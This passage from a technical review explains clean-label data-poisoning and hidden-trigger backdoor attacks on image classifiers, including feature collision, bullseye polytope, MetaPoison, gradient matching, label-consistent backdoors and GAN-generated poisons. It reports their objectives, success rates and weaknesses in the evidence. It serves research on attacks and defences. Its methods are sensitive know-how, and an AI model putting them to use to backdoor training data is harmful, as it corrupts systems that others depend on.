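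The *bullseye polytope* attack of Aghakhani and colleagues therefore fixes all the shares at $1/k$ for $k$ poisons, which places the average of the poisons on the target. The poisons themselves can still be far from the target, in opposite directions. Feature collision requires every poison to lie at the target, so *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* mistakenly states that equal shares would turn its objective into feature collision.

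With five poisons, a frozen network and a search of 800 rounds, centring raised the average success rate over eight victim networks from 37.25% to 42.5%. With ten poisons, the rate rose from 51.25% to 57.75%. When the victim trained every layer, the gain was about 18 percentage points, or 27 if the search also averaged the features over three random dropout settings. To test whether centring caused the gain, Aghakhani and colleagues fixed the shares at nine sets of unequal values. More even shares generally gave higher success rates, especially against victims whose network design was not among the surrogates. But centring hardly helped when the surrogates and victims had no training pictures in common.

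In most of the failed attacks, the victim's data contained unaltered frogs so close to the target frog that the new last layer classified it correctly despite the poisons. Letting pixel values change by 30% of their range instead of 5% raised the success rate only from about 40% to 43%. Adding more poisons did help, probably because they outnumbered the unaltered frogs around the target.

Averaging also reduces the attack's dependence on one exact photograph of the target, which made feature collision fail when the target was mirrored. Aghakhani and colleagues photographed a car from several angles and centred the poisons on the average of the photographs' features. With a frozen network, this raised the success rate on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points, to almost 50%, without any extra poisons.

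### Overlap with a trigger that the training data never shows

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) uses overlap to plant a backdoor. For example, an attacker may want a network to classify aeroplanes as frogs whenever they carry a small coloured patch. The attacker pastes the patch on aeroplane photographs but keeps these pictures private. Each poison is a photograph of a frog, altered within a budget of 16 out of 255 so that its features lie close to those of a patched aeroplane. The training data therefore contains correctly labelled frogs and no patch. After the victim trains the network's last layer on this data, the network tends to classify patched aeroplanes as frogs.

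A poison that matched a single patched picture would probably work only for that picture, with the patch in the same place. Saha and colleagues therefore draw new pictures in each round, paste the patch on them at random positions, pair each poison with a patched picture near it in feature space, and move the poison a little closer to that picture. Over many rounds, the poisons move towards the whole cluster of patched pictures.

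The experiments used pairs of ImageNet classes, with 800 training pictures per class plus 100 poisons, and a frozen AlexNet whose features the attacker knew. In one experiment, a patch covering less than 2% of the picture reduced accuracy on unseen pictures from 98% to 40%. Because there were only two classes, about 60% of the patched pictures were classified as the attacker's class.

So the overlap carries over to new pictures, but the experiment doesn't show that it carries over to new networks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated one of the original designs, the attack succeeded in 69% of trials, but only 18% when the victim was a ResNet-18. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report that the attack is ineffective when the victim trains from scratch. Their own attack also keeps the trigger out of the training data, but it matches training gradients instead of seeking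 overlap. It was the first hidden-trigger attack to work on networks trained from scratch.

### Optimising the outcome of training

Overlap is an indirect aim, since what the attacker really wants is a particular mistake after training. *MetaPoison*, the method of Huang and colleagues, pursues this directly. If $y^*$ is the label that the attacker wants for the target $t$, the poisons $P$ should solve

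$$\min_P\; L(\theta^*(P),\,t,\,y^*)$$

where $\theta^*(P)$ stands for the parameters that the victim's network ends up with after training on the poisons and the clean data. An exact solution would require tracing the effect of every pixel through the whole training run, which is infeasible for a deep network.

Huang and colleagues train a partly trained surrogate for only two more steps on data that includes the current poisons, then measure its loss on the target with the label $y^*$. They calculate how each poison pixel affected that loss and adjust the pixels to lower it. They average over 24 surrogates at different stages of training, and regularly restart these from new random weights, so that the poisons don't fit just one network at one stage of training. Poisons made with a single surrogate didn't work.

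MetaPoison compares its method with feature collision in the setting of the fifty frogs, where the victim trains every layer of a known pretrained network. Its method reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 pictures, and didn't need the faint overlay of the target. In feature-space plots from one successful attack, the five poisons did not collide with the target or even lie among pictures of its class, yet retraining still moved the target across the boundary. The plots reduce a large space to two dimensions, but points that are apart in the plot must also be apart in the full space, so this is good evidence against a collision in that case.

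When the victim trained from random weights, poisoning 1% of the data succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision had a success rate of 0% at every number of poisons tested. The poisons also worked on other network designs. Those made on a ResNet-20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two designs, but those made on a VGG13 did much worse on the ResNet-20. On Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its network and training procedure, poisoning 0.5% of CIFAR-10 succeeded in more than 15% of cases.

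The poisons may still have acquired some overlap when the network was trained from scratch. Huang and colleagues plotted the features in a victim's trained network and found the poisons on the side of their own class nearest to the target's class. In earlier layers, the poisons lay among the pictures of the target's class, and they joined their own class only at the end of the network. They conclude that the poisons had taken on features of the target, although the search did not optimize for this. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the absence of a collision, because points that coincide in a flattened plot can be far apart in the full feature space.

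Another of their experiments is harder to explain by overlap. They altered pictures of birds, correctly labelled "bird", so that the network would assign a target bird to any other class. The attack succeeded in 100% of trials with birds and 95% with aeroplanes. Bringing the target close to pictures labelled "bird" should make the network more likely to call it a bird, so something else must have caused the mistake. But the poisons were every training picture of the class, 10% of CIFAR-10, so the network may have learned the alterations as the mark of a bird, much as in the experiment of Fowl and colleagues, and failed to recognise a bird without them.

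### Matching the gradient

A network learns by computing, for each batch of pictures, the gradient of the loss with respect to its parameters and moving the parameters a short way against it. An attacker who could add the target aeroplane with the label "frog" would contribute a gradient that teaches exactly the desired mistake. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, make correctly labelled frogs that imitate this gradient. Let $g_t$ be the gradient from the mislabelled target and $g_p$ the sum of the gradients from the poisons. The attacker minimises

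$$1-\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Only the direction counts, because the size of gradients varies greatly during training. The search uses one pretrained surrogate whose parameters stay fixed, which makes it far cheaper than MetaPoison. Geiping and colleagues made poisons for the full ImageNet dataset in under four GPU-hours, and they estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days.

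They prove that if the training gradient and $g_t$ stay within 90 degrees of each other, and the training steps are small enough, every step reduces the loss on the mislabelled target. The proof doesn't establish that the loss falls far enough to change the network's answer. It also assumes the gradients stay aligned throughout training, but the attacker aligns them for only one set of parameters, so they measured the alignment while training a ResNet-18 from scratch. With the poisons, it stayed positive on average in every epoch. With clean data, it turned negative after an initial phase.

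Their comparison of objectives is the most direct test of whether overlap is needed. On each network, they changed only what the search minimised, keeping the search procedure, the single surrogate and the budgets the same. The victim trained from scratch, and poisons made up 1% of CIFAR-10. On a ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials, while the two objectives that rely on overlap, bullseye and feature collision, succeeded in 3.75% and 1.25%. On a six-layer network, the rates were 86.25%, 78.75% and 52.5%, so overlap was far more effective there. Depth wasn't the only difference between the two settings, since pixel values could change by 32 on the shallow network and 16 on the ResNet-18. Each rate comes from ten targets, with eight victim networks per target, and some have standard errors above nine percentage points.

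Geiping and colleagues also found that the poisons' features in a victim's network were distributed like those of clean pictures, without a collision. This matters for defences that search for outliers.

Gradient matching also depends on the attacker's assumptions. It succeeded every time on a victim that trained on unmodified pictures, but in only 32.5% of trials when the victim applied random crops and flips. Applying these to the poisons during the search raised the rate to 91.25%. On ImageNet, the attack worked in 80% of cases on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with 0.05% of the pictures poisoned and changes of at most 8 out of 255. That rate represents eight successes on ten targets, with one network trained for each. On Cloud AutoML, with a budget of 32, the attacker's label came first in one run out of five and was among the top five labels in all five.

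### Earlier success rates under common conditions

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because each paper chose its own networks, budgets and ways of training. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the original convex polytope experiment, the attack succeeded in 88% of trials, but the rate fell to 19% when the victim trained with random crops and flips and a more common optimiser. They also found that the effect of poisoning the same percentage of the data can vary greatly with the size of the dataset, so stating the percentage, as most papers do, isn't enough.

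Their benchmark limits every change to 8 out of 255 and gives the attacker only one known network. The table shows the benchmark results that Aghakhani and colleagues report, along with their own test on a second ResNet-18. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Attack | Frozen ResNet-18 known to the attacker | Frozen ResNet-18 with other parameters | Trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch, TinyImageNet |
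|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 6% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 10% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Hidden trigger | 10% | 6% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | 32% |

The bullseye polytope's drop from 85% to 10% is the clearest sign that overlap transfers poorly from a single surrogate. The attack did much better on unseen networks with 18 surrogates and a budget three times as large. Surrogates also matter for gradient matching. In their own run of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Geiping and colleagues made poisons with one ResNet-18 and succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, 36% on MobileNet-V2 and only 8% on VGG11. With six surrogates, two of each design, the success rate on VGG11 rose to 35%.

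### When a collision is enough

The gradient also explains why feature collision works so well on a frozen network. For a last layer with weights $W$, trained with the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient from one picture is

$$\nabla_W L=(q-e_y)\,f(x)^{\top}$$

where $q$ is the list of probabilities that the network outputs and $e_y$ is a list with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. Since $q$ depends on the picture only through $f(x)$, a poison frog with exactly the aeroplane's features produces the same gradient as the aeroplane labelled "frog". If the victim trains only this layer, a perfect collision is a perfect gradient match. In the earlier layers, the gradient also depends on the pixels and on the activations along the way, which still differ, so a collision at the end leaves much of the gradient unmatched. Geiping and colleagues mention a related suggestion by other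 researchers, that earlier attacks may have aligned gradients as a side effect.

Feature-space overlap is enough for the attack to work when the attacker knows the frozen network and the last layer is flexible enough to fit the poisons. When the attacker hasn't seen the frozen network, it helps if the poisons surround the target in the feature spaces of many surrogate networks trained on similar data. When the victim trains a modern network from scratch, deliberate overlap is usually unnecessary and often doesn't help, and the attacker does better to optimise the poisons for their effect on training.

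In the TinyImageNet column, however, the bullseye polytope beat gradient matching by 12 percentage points on a network trained from scratch, even though it was designed for pretrained networks. This test used only VGG16, while the CIFAR-10 column averages over three network designs, so the result may depend on how closely the victim's network resembles the surrogate. Aghakhani and colleagues point instead to TinyImageNet's larger pictures, but their comparison changes both the dataset and the network, so it can't separate the two explanations.

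## Why do changes computed on an adversarially trained network look more natural?

Feature collision and gradient matching both start from one photograph that the attacker wants misclassified. A backdoor trigger has to work on any image, so the attacker has no single target for the poisoned samples to overlap with. In the clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues, the attacker instead alters correctly labelled pictures, say of aeroplanes, to make them hard for a network to recognise, and then adds the trigger, a small black-and-white square in one corner.

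The alteration is necessary because a network learns little from a picture it can already classify. The gradient for the last layer contains the factor $q-e_y$, the difference between the network's output and the label. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 99%, the entry for that class is −0.01, and the picture hardly changes the weights, with or without a square in the corner. At a probability of 20%, the entry is −0.8, eighty times as large. Training then strengthens the connection between the label and whatever the picture contains. The square is easy to learn because it is the same in every poison.

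### Making the aeroplane hard to recognise

In a revised version of the paper, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, set out the method as follows. The attacker picks the class that the trigger should produce and takes some training pictures from it. Using a separate network that is already trained, the attacker looks for the permitted change to each picture $x$ that most increases the loss on its correct label $y$:

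$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x',y)$$

The maximisation that alters the picture is also the inner part of adversarial training, but the attacker solves it only once. The attacker then stamps the trigger on the altered picture, keeps the label and adds the result to the training set. The victim trains a new network from random weights.

Turner and colleagues only push the picture away from its own class, in whatever direction raises the loss most, whereas feature collision pulls a poison towards one point in feature space. The altered aeroplane may well end up among the birds in the surrogate's feature space, but this overlap is a by-product. The victim's network has to learn the square, and the alteration only stops it from classifying the picture without relying on the square. This may be why the method did so poorly in the benchmark with a frozen network, where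 the layers that compute the features can't learn to detect a new pattern.

The alteration makes the attack much more effective on CIFAR-10. Without it, the attack passed a 50% success rate for only one class, even with 1,250 poisons. When Turner and colleagues used it with an $\ell_2$ budget of 300, the attack passed 50% on half the classes with 75 poisons, or 0.15% of the training set. With 20 poisons, the alteration helped little or not at all.

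Larger budgets raised the success rate further. The earlier version tested six budgets on the aeroplane class, and 75 poisons succeeded more than 70% of the time at $\ell_2$ budgets of 600 and 1,200 and at $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 16 and 32. The success rate was near zero with 75 aeroplanes that were unaltered except for the trigger.

Accuracy on clean pictures didn't visibly change unless the attacker poisoned every picture in the class. The network then relied on the trigger alone and failed to recognise clean pictures of that class, which lowered overall accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

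Turner and colleagues also checked whether the network relies on the square. They poisoned 300 pictures of cars and tracked the loss on them during training. With the square, the loss was as low as on clean pictures, and often lower. When they removed the square from the same pictures, the loss stayed high until the end of training. The network had learned to classify these cars by the trigger rather than by the altered car, as the explanation predicts.

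The square is easy to see. A fainter version, which raises or lowers the existing pixel values by 16 instead of replacing them, needed about 300 poisons instead of 75. But the attacker can train the network on the faint square and use the bold one later. Wherever the faint square succeeded more than 20% of the time, the bold one raised the rate to almost 100%. Random crops and flips during training defeated a square in a single corner, but they made the attack stronger when the square was copied into all four corners, perhaps because they made the pictures even harder to classify.

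### Visible features and features people can't see

Turner and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as the surrogate in these experiments because large changes computed on such a network tend to make an image resemble another class. The same procedure on an ordinary network mostly produces grainy noise. They took this observation from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which also gives a simple model of why it happens.

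In the model, each example has a label of +1 or −1 and a list of numbers from which a classifier must predict it. The first number equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the others is almost pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly from zero towards the label. If there are 10,000 of these weak features and each mean is shifted by 0.03, the average of the features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy alone will use the weak features, because together they predict the label better than the first number does.

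An attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. Each shift is tiny compared with the noise, but together they reverse the average, so the classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. Adversarial training makes the weak features useless, so the classifier relies on the first number instead. Its accuracy drops to 95%, but the attacker now has to change that number by at least 1 to affect the answer, more than sixteen times as much as before.

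The same reasoning explains how the poisons look. On an ordinary network, the easiest way to raise the loss is to change thousands of weak features slightly at once, which people see as noise if they see it at all. On a robust network this mostly fails, and a change that raises the loss has to alter something larger, such as the outline of a wing. Tsipras and colleagues argue that people ignore the small changes used in adversarial training, so a network that also ignores them will be closer to human vision.

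This argument is incomplete because adversarial training removes some features that people can't see but doesn't guarantee that people use the remaining ones.

Researchers call this effect *perceptually aligned gradients*, because following the gradient of a robust network changes a picture in ways that mean something to a person. The effect is not peculiar to adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found it in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input. It doesn't seem to require much robustness either, since *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports it in networks trained with a small perturbation budget, whose accuracy on clean pictures was comparable to that of ordinary networks.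 Later work credits *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) with showing that training a network to have such gradients can make it more robust.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer a geometric explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and natural pictures occupy a thin surface, or *manifold*, in the space of all combinations. A small change to a picture can move it along the surface, to another natural picture, or off the surface. They prove that, for very small changes, a network's output responds much less to moves off the surface than to moves along it if and only if its gradient lies almost entirely along the surface.

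To see why robust training would produce such a network, take a simple form of it that penalises large gradients. The objective splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x),y)+\lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}}f(x)\|^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla^{\text{off}}f(x)\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the network's output and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the first part, the penalty conflicts with accuracy, because the network has to respond to moves along the surface to tell a frog from an aeroplane. In the second part, training can reduce the response to moves off the surface without lowering accuracy, because all the training pictures lie on the surface.

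Srinivas and colleagues call this an argument, not a proof, and support it with experiments. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods and compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, a generator whose gradients point towards more typical pictures. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. At the highest levels, the networks also stopped responding to moves along the surface, and their accuracy dropped sharply. This suggests that the most robust surrogate isn't necessarily the best one for an attacker.

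### What the robust surrogate adds to the attack

Turner and colleagues compared the two kinds of surrogate in an appendix that appears in the 2018 version of their paper but not the 2019 one. They give the results only as curves for the ten classes. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 300, poisons from an ordinary network did about as well as those from an adversarially trained one. At 600, they report "a large difference" in favour of the adversarially trained network, but don't give its size.

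So at the budget the researchers finally chose, the robust surrogate made the attack no stronger. It probably didn't make the poisons look much more natural either, since the researchers say that pictures altered within this budget hardly differ from the originals even side by side. They didn't ask anyone to compare poisons from the two surrogates. The argument for a robust surrogate applies to larger budgets, where an ordinary network would add visible noise and a robust one would add parts of another class.

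Turner and colleagues attribute the gap at 600 to this resemblance. A bird-like outline on an aeroplane is likely to mislead many networks, whereas a pattern of weak features may mislead mainly the surrogate. Changes computed on some robust surrogates also work well on unfamiliar networks. In another appendix, they computed the changes on an adversarially trained network with a very different design, trained on a different collection of pictures. The attack was weaker but still worked much better than adding the trigger to unaltered pictures.

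Recent work on robust surrogates has mostly studied adversarial examples against already trained networks, not poisons. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) used two slightly robust surrogates and reports significantly stronger transfer than with ordinary ones when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested 2,000 ImageNet pictures and found that robust networks withstand changes computed on ordinary networks fairly well but are vulnerable to those computed on other robust networks. It warns that widespread adversarial training could give attackers better surrogates.

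*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) appears to contradict these findings. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by robustness, drew one from each tenth of the ranking and found no correlation between a surrogate's robustness and the transfer of its adversarial examples. But the coefficients ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and with about ten networks even a correlation of 0.5 could be due to chance. All of these networks also had some defence, so the result is little evidence about how robust surrogates differ from ordinary ones. The best surrogate might also be a moderately robust one, which a simple correlation would miss.

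### Interpolating between classes with a generator

Turner and colleagues also made aeroplanes hard to recognise by a second method, which uses a generator trained against a discriminator. Each input $z$ to the generator $G$ is a point in its *latent space*, and moving gradually from one point to another usually produces a smooth series of plausible pictures. The attacker first searches for the points $z_1$ and $z_2$ whose pictures come closest to a photograph from the chosen class and one from another class, and then generates a picture from a mixture of them:

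$$x=G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1+\tau\,z_2\big)$$

This reproduces the first photograph at $\tau=0$ and the second at $\tau=1$. (Turner and colleagues print the two weights the other way round, which conflicts with their pictures.) The poison at $\tau=0.2$ is still recognisably from the first class.

The results were mediocre. On the deer class, mixtures below 0.2 did no better than unaltered pictures with the trigger. A mixture of 0.2 did clearly better with 300 poisons, but the adversarial changes generally worked better over all ten classes. The generator also couldn't reproduce the original photographs exactly, so the poisons differed noticeably from them even at $\tau=0$, and many were heavily distorted at 0.2.

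Both methods make the picture harder to classify, but the smoother one works less well. Turner and colleagues suggest that this is because the trigger has to do more at test time than during training. Suppose a network answers "aeroplane" when its score for that class minus its highest other score is above 0, and training raises this difference to 2 on every poison. A blurred mixture of an aeroplane and a bird gives no clear evidence for either class, so its difference without the trigger is 0, and the network can fit it by giving the trigger a weight of 2. An aeroplane with strong features of a bird might start at −5, which requires a weight of 7. The attacker later puts the trigger on a clear photograph of a frog, where the difference is −6. A weight of 2 raises it only to −4, so the attack fails, but a weight of 7 raises it to 1, so the attack succeeds.

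To test this, they added random noise to the pictures instead of using either method. A little noise strengthened the attack, but a lot of noise made it much weaker. This fits the explanation, because heavy noise removes the evidence for the correct class without adding evidence for another. But the result isn't decisive, because a network could also learn that heavy noise itself means "dog" if all the noisy pictures have that label, and then it wouldn't need the trigger.

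Directly blending the pixels of two photographs, much like the overlay in the Poison Frogs attack, produced a weaker attack than the generator did, but a stronger one than unaltered pictures.

Tsipras and colleagues found that following a robust network's gradients produces smooth transitions between classes, similar to a generator's interpolations. This method has the advantage of starting from the real photograph. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) combines a robust network with a generator. It moves through the generator's latent space along paths that change the robust network's features smoothly, to avoid changes that would affect a network but not be meaningful to a person. The method is meant for explaining a classifier's decisions rather than for poisoning.

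### Stronger changes and less plausible labels

Changes computed on a robust surrogate look natural in the sense that they form recognisable parts of objects. This makes the surrogate useful to an attacker, but it also limits how large the changes can be, because those parts belong to a class that contradicts the label. If a large change turns an aeroplane into something that looks like a bird, the label "aeroplane" becomes wrong. Turner and colleagues found that the class often appeared to have changed at $\ell_2$ budgets of 1,200, so they settled on 300, although the higher budgets were more effective.

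Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) measured how such changes affect people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They showed online participants altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal they had seen. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 30, changes computed on a robust network moved about 90% of answers away from the original category, while changes computed on an ordinary network had almost no effect. When the changes targeted a particular category, participants chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of that category within the same budget had no effect.

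Their budget isn't directly comparable with those of Turner and colleagues, because the pictures are larger and the usual scale for such budgets runs from 0 to 1. A budget of 30 spread evenly over 150,528 values changes each by about 20 out of 255. The same calculation gives about 22 for the highest $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10 and 5 for the one that Turner and colleagues chose. By this rough measure, the experiment confirms that their highest budget would make many labels look wrong, but it provides less evidence about their lowest. A person who checks labels also has more time than a fifth of a second, though the effect was much the same for viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds.

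The amount of adversarial training also mattered here. A surrogate trained with a budget of 1 misled people less than one trained with a budget of 3, and increasing the budget to 10 made the changes less effective for their size. Srinivas and colleagues likewise found a peak at intermediate robustness.

Even a robust network doesn't reliably predict what people will see in an image. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks tested agreed with people about half the time, while the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

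Exactly one of the two networks being compared agrees with whatever a person answers, so the average agreement across the four networks had to be about 50%. That figure shows only that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others. Seventeen other robust networks, which weren't used to make the images, provide a fairer measure. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between participants, and the more robust ones did no better. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) likewise finds only "sparks of alignment" with human perception in the most robust networks, and only for some classes. An attacker therefore can't rely on the surrogate to keep a label plausible and has to inspect the poisons by eye.

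Later attackers have found ways around the trade-off. One is to choose pictures that are already hard to classify instead of making them so. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) tried this with *Narcissus* (2022), a clean-label backdoor that optimises the trigger and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. The attack succeeded 56.16% of the time with randomly chosen pictures, 89.65% with hard ones and only 13.06% with easy ones. This strongly supports the idea that a network learns the trigger when it can't easily learn the picture, because all three cases used the same kind of trigger and left the objects unaltered. *Checkerboard* (2026) needs no surrogate, because its trigger comes from a fixed formula that requires neither training data nor a trained network. The paper reports that it consistently outperforms earlier clean-label attacks that keep within a norm budget.

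## Can a generator trained against a discriminator make natural-looking poisons?

Turner and colleagues blended photographs using a generator trained to make ordinary pictures. An attacker can instead train the generator to make the poisons directly. Training against a discriminator rewards only realism, so on its own it produces harmless samples. The attacker therefore adds a term to the generator's objective that rewards damage to the victim's network or overlap with another class. This term conflicts with realism to some extent, because a network learns nothing false from a picture that is typical of its class in every respect.

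### Weighing realism against damage

Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, combine three networks in a method they call pGAN. Besides the generator $G$ and the discriminator $D$, there is a classifier $C$ that represents the victim's. The objective is

$$\min_G\;\max_{D,\,C}\;\; \alpha\,V(D,G)+(1-\alpha)\,W(C,G)$$

$V$ is the objective of Goodfellow and colleagues, restricted to the class whose label the poisons carry. $W$ is the negative of the classifier's training loss on a mixture of real samples and poisons, so training the classifier lowers that loss and training the generator raises it. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, where the generator is not rewarded for realism, to 1, where the classifier has no influence and pGAN is an ordinary generator.

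The generator affects $W$ directly only through the classifier's loss on the poisons. It therefore learns to make samples that don't fit their label well. The attacker hopes that a classifier trained to fit them anyway will make mistakes on other images. Suppose the label is "5" and the generator can produce either an ordinary five or a digit halfway between a five and a three. The discriminator gives the ordinary five a 50% probability of being real, and the classifier gives it a 99% probability of being a five. For the halfway digit, these probabilities are 10% and 20%. In the generator's training step, the halfway digit then scores better whenever $\alpha$ is below about 0.73.

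Muñoz-González and colleagues illustrate the effect of $\alpha$ with two slightly overlapping clouds of points in a plane, one green and one blue. The poisons are labelled green. At $\alpha=1$ they are distributed like the green points, and as $\alpha$ decreases they move towards the region where the clouds overlap. At $\alpha=0.2$ most of them still can't be called outliers, but at $\alpha=0$ they lie far from the green cloud. When the researchers added eight poisons to forty real points and trained a simple classifier, only the poisons made with $\alpha=0$ did much damage. They think this is because the problem is simple, with only two features and classes that are easy to separate.

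The attack did more damage on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The researchers trained a network to tell threes from fives, labelled the poisons "5", and removed outliers before training. With $\alpha=0.1$, the error rate rose from 2.5% to more than 12% when poisons made up 40% of the training data. The data contained 500 images of each digit, so the poisons had replaced 400 of the fives. In a more selective attack on a network trained on all ten digits, poisoning 4% of the training data raised the share of threes classified as fives from 1.1% to 13.1%, with only a slight increase in the overall error. But 4% of the 10,000 training images is 400 poisons, and the dataset had only about a thousand images of each digit.

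The attacker chooses the labels for these poisons, so they are not clean-label, and some digits labelled "5" look like threes. The same method gave more plausible results on clothing. The poisons labelled "ankle boot" look like high-top sneakers or low boots, and some genuine pictures are just as ambiguous.

A person would reject some of the poisons' labels, but at every $\alpha$ of 0.1 or more, the outlier detector rejected a smaller share of the poisoned digits than of the genuine fives. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that the generator neglects the rare shapes found in real handwriting.

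### DeepPoison: adding a discriminator to feature collision

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPoison*, reward overlap instead of general damage. Their generator outputs a change to an existing picture $b$, which gives the poison $p$. If $t$ is a picture from the class whose features the attacker wants to add, the loss comes to

$$L(G,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\log D(b)]+\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(p))]}_{\text{realism}}\;+\;\mu\,\underbrace{d\big(f(p),f(t)\big)}_{\text{feature distance}}\;+\;\nu\,\underbrace{d'(p,b)}_{\text{pixel distance}}$$

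where $d$ and $d'$ are distance measures and $\mu$ and $\nu$ are weights. The realism term penalises anything that helps the discriminator recognise altered pictures, such as a characteristic grain, even if the change is numerically small. The feature and pixel terms work as in feature collision, moving the poison towards the other class in feature space while keeping it close to the original picture. The practical difference is that a trained generator can alter many pictures without a new search for each one.

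The researchers added features of nines to pictures of fours in MNIST, features of trucks to pictures of aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, and features of one person to pictures of another in two face datasets, LFW and CASIA. They wanted the trained network to misclassify unaltered test pictures from the class that supplied the features, for example by labelling a nine as a four. They report success rates of up to 91.74% on the face datasets when they poisoned 7% of the training data.

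DeepPoison had a higher success rate than seven other attacks on all four datasets when each attack used the same share of poisoned samples. Three of those attacks use visible marks (a small patch, a pair of glasses and a watermark). The others include feature collision, the hidden-trigger attack and one that changes the network's last layer.

Keeping the victim's feature extractor fixed favoured an attack based on overlap. A share of 7% is also large. In CIFAR-10 it would come to 3,500 of the 5,000 aeroplanes, whereas gradient matching needed 1% of the training set or less on networks trained from scratch. The comparison with feature collision isn't quite fair, because Shafahi and colleagues designed that attack to match one photograph, but Chen and colleagues used it to match a central point in feature space.

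Outside MNIST, each success rate comes from a single pair of classes. On MNIST, the researchers also tried other pairs and found that the attack worked better when the digits looked more alike. The main MNIST result uses fours and nines, which are fairly similar, so it may be better than a typical pair would give.

### How well the evidence supports DeepPoison's claims

*DeepPoison* claims in its abstract that the poisons are indistinguishable from ordinary samples "by both defensive methods and manual visual inspection". The evidence for the visual claim is a figure with example pictures. Chen and colleagues didn't ask any participants to look at the poisons, and they write that the examples seem to show "the deterioration of the image quality". They say the same of feature collision and the hidden-trigger attack, which use no discriminator.

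The paper therefore gives no reason to think the discriminator is responsible for any stealth the poisons have. The researchers don't report training the generator without the realism term and comparing the pictures, which would have tested the discriminator's contribution. They also don't state the weights $\mu$ and $\nu$ or the size of the resulting changes. They report that the attack kept a high success rate when the defender removed anomalous samples, but they also say those defences didn't easily catch feature-collision or hidden-trigger poisons.

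It's also unclear which networks the method uses. The abstract describes a generator and two discriminators, the second being the target model. The method section describes a generator, one discriminator and a feature extractor, with only the generator and discriminator trained against each other. If the method section is right, the method differs from pGAN, which also trains a classifier on the poisons while the generator is still changing. With a fixed feature extractor, we can't tell whether a victim that retrains its early layers would undo the overlap.

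Chen and colleagues misread one of their statistical tests. They test the hypothesis that DeepPoison is less effective than each of four other attacks, obtain eight p-values from 0.03 to 0.57, and treat any value above 0.05 as showing that the hypothesis is false. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true, so a high value means that the data don't contradict it. Seven of the eight values therefore provide no significant evidence that DeepPoison is better. Only the value of 0.03, for the hidden-trigger attack without a defence, would count against the hypothesis, but the researchers read it as an exception in that attack's favour. The plotted success rates are better evidence than this test.

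Shafahi and colleagues had already made a poisoning attack work on unaltered test samples in 2018, with the aeroplane photographs. *DeepPoison* also calls its own attack the first to do this, although it says that feature collision needs no change to the test picture.

### Discriminators that don't judge realism

A paper may call a network a discriminator even if the network doesn't judge how natural a picture looks. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, describe an early method by Yang and colleagues in which the generator's opponent is the target model. The advantage was that the generator produced poisons up to 239 times faster than a gradient-based method.

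In *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators*, van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues (2022) use a classifier with random weights as the discriminator and never train it. Their generator learns to alter pictures so that this classifier gives the correct label, which produces patterns that are easy to learn but useless on clean pictures. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 pictures altered this way classified about 10% of clean test pictures correctly, compared with 94% after clean training. Using a well-trained classifier as the discriminator lowered accuracy by only 2%. If the altered pictures look natural, it is because no pixel value can change by more than 8 out of 255.

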